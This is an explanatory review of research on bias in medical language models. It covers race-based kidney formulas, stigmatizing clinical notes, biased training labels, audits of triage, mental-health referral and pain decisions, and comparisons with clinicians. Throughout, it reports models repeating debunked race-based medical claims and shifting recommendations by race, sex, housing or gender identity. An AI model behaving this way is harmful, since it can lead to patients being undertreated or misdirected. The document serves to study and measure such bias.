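For *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each, between May and August 2023. Every model gave some answers based on debunked ideas about race. ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes recommended the race-based kidney formula even when the question didn't mention race, and gave the claim about muscle mass as the reason. All four models described differences in skin thickness that do not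 exist. But all four correctly answered that white people do not have larger brains, and GPT-4 correctly answered every time that Black and white patients have the same pain threshold.

Omiye and colleagues suggest that the models absorbed older sources because training doesn't assess the quality of research. This is plausible because authors had explained the race-based formula for more than twenty years, and the correction was only two years old. When a model learns by prediction, a passage from a 2010 textbook counts as much as one of the same length from 2022. Human feedback may have corrected the answers on notorious subjects such as brain size, but the companies did not disclose enough about their training for anyone to check.

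In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the error in three models from 2023 and 2024. They invented 20,000 patients, asked each model to estimate each patient's kidney function, and fitted the answers to an equation of the same form as the official one. The fit gave each model's implicit multiplier for Black patients.

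| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients |
|---|---|
| Official formula, 2009 | 1.159 |
| Official formula, 2021 | none |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

GPT-4's multiplier is so close to the discarded one that the old formula is a likely source, since there is no reason to expect a vague prejudice to produce a figure of 15 percent. But GPT-4 was not simply calculating the formula, because its estimates averaged 111.7, compared with 97.4 from the 2009 version. Gemini made almost no adjustment, so a model can learn from human writing without reproducing this error.

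Training on medical text instead of web text does not necessarily reduce bias. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compares models trained on HC4, an 89-billion-token collection of healthcare text, with models trained on general web text. The HC4 models overprescribed opioids to American Indian and Middle Eastern patients and underprescribed them to the elderly, while the web-trained models had different patterns. Because the researchers controlled the training, their comparison is better evidence of how text influences a model than a test of a finished commercial model, although their models also differed in design.

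### What clinicians write about patients

*Stigmatizing language* is wording in a patient's record that doubts, blames or belittles the patient. Three large American studies used software to count it. In *Negative Patient Descriptors*, Sun and colleagues (2022) searched 40,113 notes from an urban teaching hospital for words such as "resistant" and "noncompliant". After adjustment for health and social characteristics, Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of white patients of having at least one such word in their notes. For example, if 5 percent of white patients had one, about 12 percent of comparable Black patients would.

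Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022) found a smaller difference in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*. Of 48,651 admission notes, 2.5 percent contained stigmatizing language, and the probability of such language was 0.67 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients. In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach and colleagues (2025) searched 13 million notes for words that undermined or supported patients' credibility. Undermining words appeared in fewer than 1 percent of notes, but their odds were 29 percent higher for Black patients than for white patients, and the odds of supportive words were 18 percent lower.

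All three differences are in the same direction, but their size depends on which words the researchers count and in which hospitals. The counts also can't show whether a particular description was unfair. Keeling (2023), in *Algorithmic bias, generalist models, and clinical medicine*, quotes a caution from Sun and colleagues that negative words may reflect a habit of the whole system more than the prejudice of individual clinicians. For example, a patient who misses appointments because there is no bus can be recorded as "noncompliant", and a model trained on that note learns the word but not the reason for the missed appointments.

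Hospitals seldom publish their notes, so learning bias from them is mainly a risk for models that developers train on private records. One such model, GatorTron, was trained on more than 90 billion words, according to Han and colleagues. If "noncompliant" follows descriptions of Black patients more often than descriptions of other patients in such notes, a model trained to predict the next word learns to give it a higher probability there. Zack and colleagues cite a model trained on clinical notes that predicted hospital readmissions significantly less well for Black patients. Biased wording in the notes could explain this result, but so could shorter or less complete notes. Stigmatizing language can also reach a model through the prompt, even if the model wasn't trained on records.

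### Why deleting race does not remove it

Deleting race from clinical notes before training may not prevent a model from learning racial bias. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam and colleagues (2022) removed explicit mentions of race from notes and trained models to predict each patient's race. The models could do so, but physicians who read the same notes could not predict race accurately. In a simulation, models trained on the redacted notes still reproduced racial differences in treatment.

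Models can succeed at this because many weak clues add up. If the clues are independent, probability theory gives

odds after the clues = odds before × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ,

where each *r* is how many times more common a clue is in one group than in the other. Suppose a note contains ten clues, each only 1.3 times as common among Black patients as among white patients. A doctor would hardly notice any of them. But if the odds start out even, they rise to 1.3¹⁰, or about 14 to 1, which is a probability of 93 percent. Real clues overlap, so the actual gain would be smaller. They could include diagnoses, medications, neighborhoods, quoted dialect and the stigmatizing language itself.

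Deleting race can still stop a model from applying a crude rule such as the kidney multiplier. But a counterfactual test that changes only the stated race can miss bias that comes from the indirect clues, since both versions of the text contain them.

### Past decisions as the right answer

To train a model to recommend treatment, developers need examples with correct answers, called labels. The easiest labels to get are the decisions doctors made. But *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) summarizes earlier research as showing that physicians undertreat Black patients' pain compared with white patients', regardless of the setting or type of pain. If a record says that a patient in severe pain went home without medication, the model is trained to treat that decision as correct.

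Suppose 100 white and 100 Black patients have equally severe pain, and doctors gave strong painkillers to 70 of the white patients and 50 of the Black patients. Training minimizes the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to each doctor's actual decision. A model that gives every patient a 60 percent chance of treatment scores 0.673. A model that gives white patients 70 percent and Black patients 50 percent scores 0.652, and lower is better. Training therefore favors the model that copies the doctors' gap, and an accuracy test on records from the same hospital would favor it too. Deleting race would help only if the model could not infer it from the rest of the note.

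*Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in general-purpose models. Given real patients' cases, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to predict higher costs and longer hospital stays for white patients, which mirrors actual differences in care. Such predictions may be accurate, but they become harmful if a hospital uses them to decide how much care someone needs. The study examined only the models' outputs, so the connection to past care is an inference.

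The clearest evidence about labels comes from an older kind of software, a program that used past spending to estimate patients' health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) reported that changing the label reduced the program's bias by about 84 percent. This result is a reason to doubt the claim in *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications* (Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat et al., 2025) that models trained on historical records without careful consideration will "inevitably" learn past injustices. Developers can avoid copying the original decisions by asking physicians to judge the cases again or by using patients' later health as the label, although the new judgments may have their own biases.

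### What tuning adds and what it leaves in place

Fine-tuning a model on very little text can bias it. For an experiment on whether people follow biased advice, researchers deliberately biased GPT-2, an early language model, by fine-tuning it on 2,000 sentences. They chose the sentences and the model's advice changed accordingly, which is direct evidence that the text caused the bias. But 2,000 sentences might not have the same effect on a much larger model with more safety training.

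Training on human preferences can make a model's open statements less prejudiced. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. When asked about African Americans, GPT-3.5 gave more favorable adjectives, averaging 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.22 for GPT-3. The adjectives the models linked to African American English showed no statistically significant change (−1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5). Human feedback probably caused the improvement, but OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. Raters can also introduce their own biases, as Zack and colleagues note.

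Yahia and colleagues looked inside smaller models to see what tuning had changed. They compared each model before and after post-training, using the average of

log *P*(stereotyped sentence) − log *P*(opposite sentence),

adjusted for sentence length. The preference for stereotypes about professions rose by 14.1 percent in OLMo 2 and 9.7 percent in Qwen2.5, but fell by 8.9 percent in Llama 3.2. For race, it fell slightly in all three.

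They then tested whether the tuned models still relied on what they had learned in pretraining. They ran a sentence through a model and saved its internal values. Next, they added random noise to the word that named the group, which weakened the stereotyped preference. They then restored the saved values one location at a time and measured how much of the preference returned. For example, if the noise lowered the preference from 0.10 to 0.02 and restoring the values at one location raised it to 0.08, that location would have recovered 75 percent of the loss.

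In the decisive step, the researchers swapped values between the two versions of a model. Values saved before post-training restored the preference in the tuned model about as well as the tuned model's own values did, and the reverse was also true. Because the researchers intervened in the models directly, this shows that the internal patterns behind the stereotypes survived the tuning and still affected the models' preferences. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, whose developers may also tune them more heavily. The test also measured the probabilities of whole sentences, and a tuned model that assigns a stereotype a high probability may still not write it when a doctor asks a question.

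## How large the bias in current models is

The reported gap between patient groups in models' decisions ranges from no detectable difference to more than 70 percentage points. Its size depends heavily on which decision researchers ask about and which patients they compare.

### One emergency patient, 32 backgrounds

In one of the largest audits, Mahmud Omar and his colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases. They gave each case 32 different patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). Although the clinical details were identical, the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients. Some models also recommended mental-health evaluations because of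 the patient's background.

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier, smaller round of the experiment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 cases, and two physicians checked 200 of them. Each case appeared once without any identity label and once with each of 23 labels for characteristics such as race, income, housing and sexual orientation. GPT-4o and eight open models, whose weights anyone can download, then answered four multiple-choice questions about each version: whether the patient was urgent, how much testing was needed, where treatment should take place (at home, under observation, on a ward or in intensive care) and whether a mental-health assessment was indicated. This produced 432,000 answers (9 models × 500 cases × 24 versions × 4 questions).

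The differences were small for urgency but large for mental-health assessment. Only two of the nine models gave any group an urgency score significantly different from the unlabelled patient's. Llama 3.1 70B scored Black and Native American patients 2.7 percent higher, and Gemma 2 9B scored unhoused patients 3.0 percent higher. Qwen2 72B's scores for testing were 7.4 percent higher for high-income patients. GPT-4o's recommendations for mental-health assessment rose by 73.3 percent for unhoused patients and 40.6 percent for transgender men.

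The models tended to rate marginalized patients' cases as more urgent and to recommend more invasive care for them, so most of these differences do not resemble the undertreatment that Black patients get from doctors. These recommendations could still harm patients, because invasive procedures carry risks and a mental-health referral may lead the next doctor to take physical symptoms less seriously.

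*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases, 32 labels and an unlabelled version. GPT-5 showed no improvement on GPT-4o and seemed worse on several measures. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, it advised mental-health screening in every case, compared with 41 to 73 percent for comparable groups with GPT-4o. It also gave several marginalized groups higher urgency but less advanced testing, which would be odd if it were simply being more careful with them.

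In May 2026, *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* tested OpenEvidence, which bases its answers on medical literature, with the same four questions, 100 cases and 20 labels. OpenEvidence's advice differed sharply between groups only on mental-health screening. It recommended screening in 78 to 87 percent of responses for unhoused patients, 47 percent for Black transgender women, 22 to 24 percent for transgender patients in general, and 9 percent for patients with no label. The paper also examined 193 written explanations and traced the difference to their structure and tone. This matters because clinicians read the explanation along with the recommendation.

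In these three audits, models over-referred unhoused and transgender patients to mental-health care, but some of the same researchers later found the opposite in cases of dizziness. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 100 cases in 34 versions, with five yes-or-no questions, and repeated everything ten times. The models referred unhoused patients to mental-health care less often, by 7.7 percentage points, and the drop was 9.1 points for Black unhoused patients and 12.2 for Black transgender women. They recommended brain imaging 4.0 points more often for low-income patients, who had got less testing in the large Mount Sinai audit. A hospital therefore can't assume that a gap measured on one complaint has the same size or direction on another.

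### Women and men in triage

The triage audit by Young and Matthews swapped only the patient's sex and first name. Each of the five models changed its urgency rating in at least 9.9 percent of pairs, but many of those changes cancel out. Gemini-3-Flash, for example, changed its rating in 117 of every 1,000 pairs. The woman got the less urgent rating in about 67 of those pairs and the man in about 50, so the net disadvantage to women was 17 per 1,000. The last column of the table gives this net figure for each model.

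| Model | Answers that changed | Changes against women for each change against men | Net changes against women per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 44 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −18 |

The results for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral-Small-3.2 are consistent with no difference between the sexes. Nemotron-3-Super, which changed its answers most often, slightly disadvantaged men. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 had a net gap of more than two percentage points.

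An average over all complaints can hide a larger gap in one of them. For chest pain, DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man as less urgent in 10. Gemini-3-Flash rated the woman as less urgent almost five times as often as it did the man. Women with chest pain already wait longer than men, and delays can be fatal.

The models' bias differed from the known pattern in human care. Among people hospitalized for heart attacks, younger women have fared worst relative to men of the same age. In Gemini-3-Flash, only older women were at a disadvantage. The ratio was 0.91 at ages 18 to 44 and 2.13 at 65 and over.

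These gaps are also small compared with the models' ordinary errors. Gemini-3-Flash, the most accurate of the five, gave the same rating as the hospital's staff in only 44.3 percent of cases. Of the patients the staff put in the most urgent category, it rated 78 percent one level too low. The staff's ratings are an imperfect standard because they may also be biased, but failing to recognize patients who need resuscitation endangers both sexes.

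### GPT-4 on diagnosis, tests and honesty

Zack and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 19 teaching cases for which the list of likely diagnoses should not depend on race or sex. They made a version of each case for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes, and ran each version 25 times. In seven of the 19 cases, the patient's race, ethnicity or sex significantly changed how high GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis.

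The clearest example is the case of a sexually active teenager with a sore throat caused by infectious mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked mononucleosis first for every white patient, but for only 84 percent of Black men and 64 percent of Hispanic and Asian men. For the rest, it ranked gonorrhea of the throat first. In another case, a patient was short of breath because of a blood clot in the lung. GPT-4 ranked panic and anxiety higher for women (average position 7.5) than for men (8.6). But it ranked the clot first for both sexes, so this difference would probably matter less to a doctor.

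Across all 19 cases, GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging 9 percent less often for Black patients than for white ones. In a separate heart case, submitted 200 times for each sex, GPT-4 rated a stress test as highly important in 71 percent of answers about a man and 58 percent of answers about a woman.

GPT-4's judgments of patients' honesty were harder to predict, and no single group was judged more harshly in every case. On a scale from 1 to 5, it agreed more strongly that a white man was exaggerating his pain (3.84) than that a Black man (2.76) or a Black woman (2.24) was, the reverse of the usual stereotype. But it was more inclined to judge that a Black man was abusing the painkiller Percocet than that a woman of any group was.

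*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* later repeated the part of this work in which models invent typical patients. The racial mix of the invented patients was off by more than 20 percentage points for at least one group in 12 of 18 diseases with GPT-4, 14 with o3-mini and 16 with DeepSeek-R1. For sex, the counts were 12, 10 and 12. Reasoning before answering therefore brought no clear improvement. But the researchers didn't rerun GPT-4 alongside the newer models or repeat the tests of diagnosis or imaging.

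### Telling bias from noise

Part of a flip rate can be instability, because a model chooses its words partly at random. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this instability by running 16 invented cases through six models, up to ten times each with identical wording, and recording six yes-or-no decisions. Repeated answers disagreed in 2.5 percent of comparisons for Qwen3 4B and 23.7 percent for Phi-3 mini. For a model that the service identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, the figure was 8.7 percent overall, ranging from 2.2 percent (transfer to intensive care) to 17.9 percent (caution about controlled drugs).

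This affects how to interpret a flip rate. Suppose a model recommends admission with probability *p* when the patient is a man and *q* when she is a woman. If each version runs once, the chance that the two answers differ is

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = ½[2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] + (*q* − *p*)².

The part in square brackets is noise. It adds the rate at which two identical prompts about the man would get different answers and the same rate for the woman, and the ½ averages them. Only the last term comes from the patient's sex, and squaring makes it tiny.

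For example, suppose the model admits the man 40 percent of the time and the woman 30 percent. If each case is run twice, the two decisions will differ 48 percent of the time for the man and 42 percent for the woman, an average of 45 percent. Swapping the sex between runs gives a flip rate of 46 percent. The gap of ten percentage points raises the flip rate by only one point, so an auditor who compared 46 with 45 would probably conclude that the model was fair.

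The direction of the flips shows the bias much more clearly. The model admits the man but not the woman in 0.4 × 0.7 = 28 percent of pairs, and the woman but not the man in 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 percent. The difference is ten points, the same as the gap in admission rates. If sex had no effect, the flips would split evenly apart from chance, which McNemar's test, a standard statistical test, can check. The test can still miss bias that disfavors women in some cases and men in others.

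By this standard, the large mental-health findings are secure, because noise could not plausibly explain the difference between 9 and 78 percent. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that in the published Mount Sinai study, Omar's group also reran 100 cases five times on all nine models and found no significant difference between the runs. Individual answers may still have changed from run to run, but the study compares averages, which were stable.

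The small differences are less certain. The 2024 version of the study treated any result with *p* below 0.05 as significant. With 23 labels, nine models and four questions, there are 828 possible comparisons, and about 41 of them could be significant by chance alone. Llama 3.1 70B's higher urgency scores for Black patients (*p* = 0.035) could be one of these chance results.

A model that answers identical prompts consistently can still be sensitive to irrelevant changes. When Young and Matthews gave Gemini-3-Flash 499 pairs of identical prompts, its answers differed in only two pairs, so randomness cannot explain its flip rate of 11.7 percent. They also replaced each patient's first name with another typical of the same sex and race, such as Aaliyah for Keisha. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its answer in 9.9 percent of these pairs, almost as often as when they changed both name and sex, and the changes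 fell evenly in both directions. When they changed only the sex, 11.0 percent of answers changed, and the changes went against women 1.57 times as often as against men. So most of DeepSeek's flips would probably have happened with any small edit, but the tilt against women came from the patient's sex.

### What an identity label does to a prompt

A doctor asking about chest pain would rarely add that the patient is bisexual or has a high income. When a writer mentions such a fact, readers tend to assume it is relevant, and a model trained on human writing may also treat it as relevant. Mentioning it in a short question could therefore have a larger effect than including it in the middle of a long chart.

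Another problem with comparing a labelled patient with an unlabelled one is that the two prompts differ in length as well as identity. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) added a block of "additional patient context" to one version of each case and nothing to the other, so an irrelevant sentence in the same place might also have shifted the answer. Comparing two labels would be better. OpenEvidence's results also differ between labels, since unhoused patients got far more screening recommendations than transgender patients.

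Labels can also make a model look fairer than it is. Developers train models to be careful when race is stated openly, and Hofmann's group used dialect to find prejudice that direct questions did not reveal. Names are a subtler cue, but a model may respond to something about "Greg" that is unrelated to being white or male.

The form of the question also affects a model's answers. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested models on hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only by name. Asking for a rating instead of a ranking changed the answers about as much as the demographic differences did. An auditor who uses only one format can't tell how much the result depends on it.

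### Differences that may have a medical reason

Some gaps reflect real differences in disease. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini on a patient with a persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. Only the stated age and sex varied, and each model ran each version 30 times. The models sent young women to the emergency room less often than young men, and Gemini 3.5 Flash sent no young women there.

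The models tended to diagnose the young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, which is raised pressure inside the skull without a tumor. The condition is associated with women of childbearing age, so the diagnosis is a sensible guess. For men, the models kept a tumor or other growth as a possible cause.

The medical facts may justify a different diagnosis for women and men with these symptoms without justifying a difference in urgency. Suppose that, among young adults with these symptoms, ten women and ten men have a tumor, 30 of each have some other cause, and 60 women but only 15 men have the pressure disorder. The chance of a tumor is then 10 percent for a woman and 18 percent for a man, so it is correct to rate a tumor as less likely in the woman. But a 10 percent chance of a brain tumor is still a reason for an urgent scan, and the pressure disorder can itself damage eyesight.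 The experiment used a single set of symptoms, so it doesn't show how often models wrongly treat a woman's case as less urgent.

The very large gap in OpenEvidence's advice on mental-health screening could come from a modest difference in estimated risk. A model that recommends screening whenever it estimates the risk of mental illness at 20 percent or more would screen nobody in a group with a 15 percent risk and everybody in a group with a 25 percent risk. Whether such a gap is acceptable depends on how the advice affects patients. An offer of screening might help an unhoused person who seldom sees a doctor, or it might distract the doctor from the chest pain that brought the person in. The audits measure only the advice, so they can't show whether the gap is acceptable.

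There is some evidence that GPT-4 does not make good use of differences in disease rates between groups. If it did, it should identify a disease more reliably in the groups where the disease is more common, but Zack and colleagues found that it did not do so consistently.

### A stricter audit with small effects

Young and Matthews, who also ran the triage audit, found almost no bias in a second audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, published in November 2026. They tested 17 models on six pain cases of their own, and 14 of those models also on 50 cases written by clinicians. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam, an open model released in October 2026. For each case, the model rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a treatment. The patient belonged to one of four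 racial or ethnic groups and one of two sexes, which the prompt either stated or suggested through a name.

The design deals with several of the problems above. Every patient had an identity, and the researchers compared each one with a white man who had the same condition. They used several names for each group, measured how often answers changed on identical prompts, and corrected for the number of comparisons. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant. On the 50 clinician-written cases, the largest difference in pain rating was 0.17 points out of 10. Changing the patient's identity altered an answer only about half a percentage point more often than repeating the same prompt did.

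Six differences were significant under a less strict correction applied separately to each model's results. All six favored Black patients, who got higher pain ratings or were offered opioids more often than white men. These differences came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Beam and gpt-oss 120B.

The choice of model affected the recommendation far more than the patient's race did. Llama 3.2 3B recommended the higher opioid dose for the white man in 93 percent of answers, while Gemma 3 12B did so in 6 percent.

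The evidence on opioids is weaker than the evidence on pain ratings. In 68 of 238 comparisons, the data could not rule out a gap of five percentage points in how often the model offered an opioid, and the largest gap they could not rule out was about 16 points. Many of the models also offered an opioid to nearly every patient, which left little room for a gap. The clinical expert who wrote the 50 cases thought an opioid was right in all of them, so the decisions were fairly clear. Tessler and colleagues found smaller gaps when the case gave clearer diagnostic information, which may partly explain why the pain audit found little bias.

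A vignette can hide bias if it includes the patient's own pain score. In an early trial, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.2 3B repeated that score in every answer, so neither could show a gap. The researchers removed the score from the main experiment, but real charts usually contain one, and a model might then repeat whatever number the nurse wrote down.

The pain audit conflicts less with the Mount Sinai audits than it seems to. It varied only race and sex, while the largest effects in the Mount Sinai audits came from housing and gender identity, and were on mental-health care rather than pain. In the 2024 Mount Sinai data, race had little effect on urgency either. Young and Matthews also describe a triage audit that was checked against patients' later outcomes. In that audit, homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did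 not. One plausible explanation is that developers have trained models to be careful about race and sex but have paid less attention to homelessness and addiction.

Two results don't fit this explanation well. DeepSeek-V3.1 treated women with chest pain as less urgent even though the prompt stated their sex explicitly. In a benchmark of 4,806 paired medical questions that Young and Matthews cite, the accuracy of twelve models differed by 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups. So stated identity can still matter for some models and tasks.

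It is also unclear whether newer models are fairer. GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed significant differences by race and sex on the same clinician-written pain cases, which suggests progress since then, but GPT-5's results on mental health suggest the reverse. The proprietary models in the pain audit were small, cheap versions, and their makers' largest models might behave differently.

The settings of a single model can also matter. When Young and Matthews switched on step-by-step reasoning in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often overall. In prompts that stated the patient's race and sex, the estimated gap in offers between Black women and white men grew by 11 points with reasoning on, though not quite significantly after correction. A hospital that tests a model with reasoning off would need to retest the model if it later turned reasoning on.

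## How biased clinicians are, and how models compare

The averaging formula implies that a model narrows a clinician's gap only if the model's own gap is smaller or favors the other group. Clinicians' gaps in real care can be large. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) cites an emergency-room study in which 57 percent of Black patients and 74 percent of white patients got painkillers for broken limbs, although both groups reported similar pain. Young and Matthews review an emergency-care study in which 45 percent of women and 56 percent of men with similar pain scores got an opioid.

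Such figures don't show how much of the difference comes from clinicians' prejudice. Justman (2025) accepts in *Theory vs. Evidence* that racial disparities are well documented but thinks their causes are less clear, because investigators often lacked clinical or socioeconomic data that might help explain them. Vignette experiments avoid this problem.

### Beliefs about race and ratings of pain

Hoffman's group ran the 2016 experiment that Deb and Rodman later repeated on models. In it, 222 white American medical students and residents read two cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone. Each case stated the patient's race and gave a matching name, such as Darnell or Connor. The trainees rated each patient's pain and wrote down what they would prescribe. The researchers counted an opioid as the accurate choice because most of the ten experienced physicians they consulted had recommended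 one in both cases.

The trainees then judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and white people, 11 of them false. About half rated at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. Forty percent of first-year students and 25 percent of residents endorsed the claim that Black people have thicker skin than white people.

The patient's race had no significant overall effect on the pain ratings, because trainees with many false beliefs and trainees with few showed opposite gaps that almost cancelled out. Trainees with many false beliefs (one standard deviation above the mean) rated the Black patient's pain 0.45 points lower than the white patient's, and were 15 percentage points less likely to choose an accurate treatment for the Black patient. Trainees with few false beliefs (one standard deviation below the mean) rated the Black patient's pain 0.48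 points higher and showed no significant gap in treatment.

Hoffman and colleagues didn't randomly assign the beliefs, so their experiment doesn't prove that the beliefs caused the gap. The treatment result is also a little fragile, because its *p*-value was just above 0.05 under two of the alternative statistical methods they tried.

In March 2024, Deb and Rodman gave the same cases and statements to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. They created a synthetic "twin" of each trainee by putting the trainee's age, sex and year of training into the prompt, and ran the prompts 25 times.

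| Who answered | False statements accepted | Median pain rating |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 12% | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 7 |
| Gemini Pro | 24% | 6 |

Pain ratings did not differ significantly by race, or between the trainees and the models. When the researchers analyzed all three together, they found the same interaction as in 2016, in which more false beliefs went with a lower chance that a Black patient would get a rating above 7. The odds ratio was 0.09, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.64, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is fairly clear. They found no sign that the pattern differed between trainees and models, but for GPT-4 the confidence interval for that comparison ran from 0.00 to more than 1,300, so the data could hardly have revealed a difference.

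The experiment only partly supports Rodman's premise that models share their users' biases. Both models accepted false statements about race, but neither showed a clear gap in its ratings.

Newer models appear to have smaller gaps than many individual trainees. In Young and Matthews's pain audit, the largest gap for any model on the clinician-written cases was 0.17 points on the same 0-to-10 scale, whereas trainees with many or few false beliefs had gaps of almost half a point. This comparison is rough because the models and trainees were given different cases.

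### A filmed patient with chest pain

*The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* (Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues, 2021) found a clear average gap among practicing clinicians. Each of 840 clinicians watched a film of a 65-year-old patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. The actors wore the same clothes and followed the same script, and the films came with the same abnormal electrocardiogram. Clinicians estimated the patient's risk of a serious heart problem within 30 days and chose one of four treatments. Guidelines called for sending the patient to the emergency department. The most dangerous option was to prescribe a daily aspirin and see the patient again in a week.

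At first, 22 percent of clinicians sent the white man to the emergency department, compared with 14 percent for the Black woman. About 23 percent chose the aspirin and a return visit for him, compared with 30 percent for her. Their risk estimates were equally accurate for both patients, so the gap seems to have arisen when they decided what to do about the risk.

All the clinicians then watched the film and answered twice more. Those in the control group did so alone, and their recommendations hardly changed. The others also saw the average risk estimate of four anonymous colleagues who had watched the same film. In this group, the referral rate for the Black woman rose from 14 to 27 percent, while the rate for the white man did not change significantly. By the end, the two rates did not differ significantly, although with only seven trials the study could have missed a smaller gap.

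Centola and colleagues attribute the improvement to how people revise their opinions. Clinicians whose estimates were far off changed them more than those who were nearly right, so the group moved toward its more accurate members. Better estimates helped the Black woman most, because clinicians had been more likely to undertreat her.

The result shows that seeing colleagues' numerical risk estimates, and nothing else from them, can reduce a gap that remains when clinicians reflect alone. A model could also supply a risk estimate, but this study doesn't show whether doctors would respond to it in the same way. The control group also complicates the idea that a model does harm by preventing second thoughts, since thinking again did not help these clinicians unless they learned what others thought.

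There was only one film of each patient, so other differences between the two actors might have affected the answers. The experiment also can't separate the effects of race and sex, because they changed together. *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023), a trial of GPT-4's advice, has the same limitation because it also compared a white man with a Black woman. Centola's group recruited partly through Reddit and Facebook, so their clinicians were probably younger than average.

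### A model that imitates triage nurses

A hospital can't easily ask its nurses to assess thousands of patients twice. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to imitate the nurses and tested the model. They used half of 144,888 emergency visits to Bordeaux University Hospital to fine-tune Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion weights, to predict the urgency rating the nurse had given. On the other half, the model agreed with the nurses about as well as human raters typically agree with one another.

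A second model then rewrote each test record to change the patient's sex, and the researchers compared the imitation's ratings of the two versions. The rating changed in 8.4 percent of pairs. Changing a man to a woman lowered the rated urgency more often than it raised it, by 1.3 percentage points. Changing a woman to a man raised the rated urgency more often than it lowered it, by 0.8 points.

Comparing both directions helps separate the effect of sex from the effect of rewriting. If being female adds *s* points toward "less urgent" and rewriting adds *e* points whichever way the sex changes, then *s* + *e* = 1.3 and −*s* + *e* = −0.8, so *s* is 1.05 and *e* is 0.25. The researchers' pooled estimate of the effect of sex is 1.1 points.

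This precaution matters because the model was sensitive to inconsistent records. When the researchers changed the sex field but not the notes, ratings became less urgent by a net 3.8 points, both for women relabelled as men and for men relabelled as women. Bias against women can't explain a drop in both groups.

The same method gave a gap of 2.2 points on records from a Boston hospital. These net figures use the same measure as Young and Matthews's triage audit, which also drew on Boston emergency records.

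| What gave the ratings | Net changes against women per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44 |
| Imitation of Boston triage staff | 22 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17 |
| Imitation of Bordeaux nurses | 11 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | −5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | −18 |

If the imitations are accurate, DeepSeek-V3.1 is about twice as biased against women as the Boston staff, and Gemini-3-Flash is about as biased as they are. GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral-Small-3.2 are closer to neutral. A hospital's choice of model could therefore widen or narrow its triage gap. But the studies selected and wrote up their cases differently, so small differences in the table mean little.

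The imitations may also not capture the nurses' bias accurately, because a fine-tuned model could carry over stereotypes from its pretraining. To check this, Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained a smaller model from scratch on the Bordeaux records alone. It showed a similar asymmetry between the sexes on one measure and a weaker one on another, so most of the bias probably came from the hospital's records.

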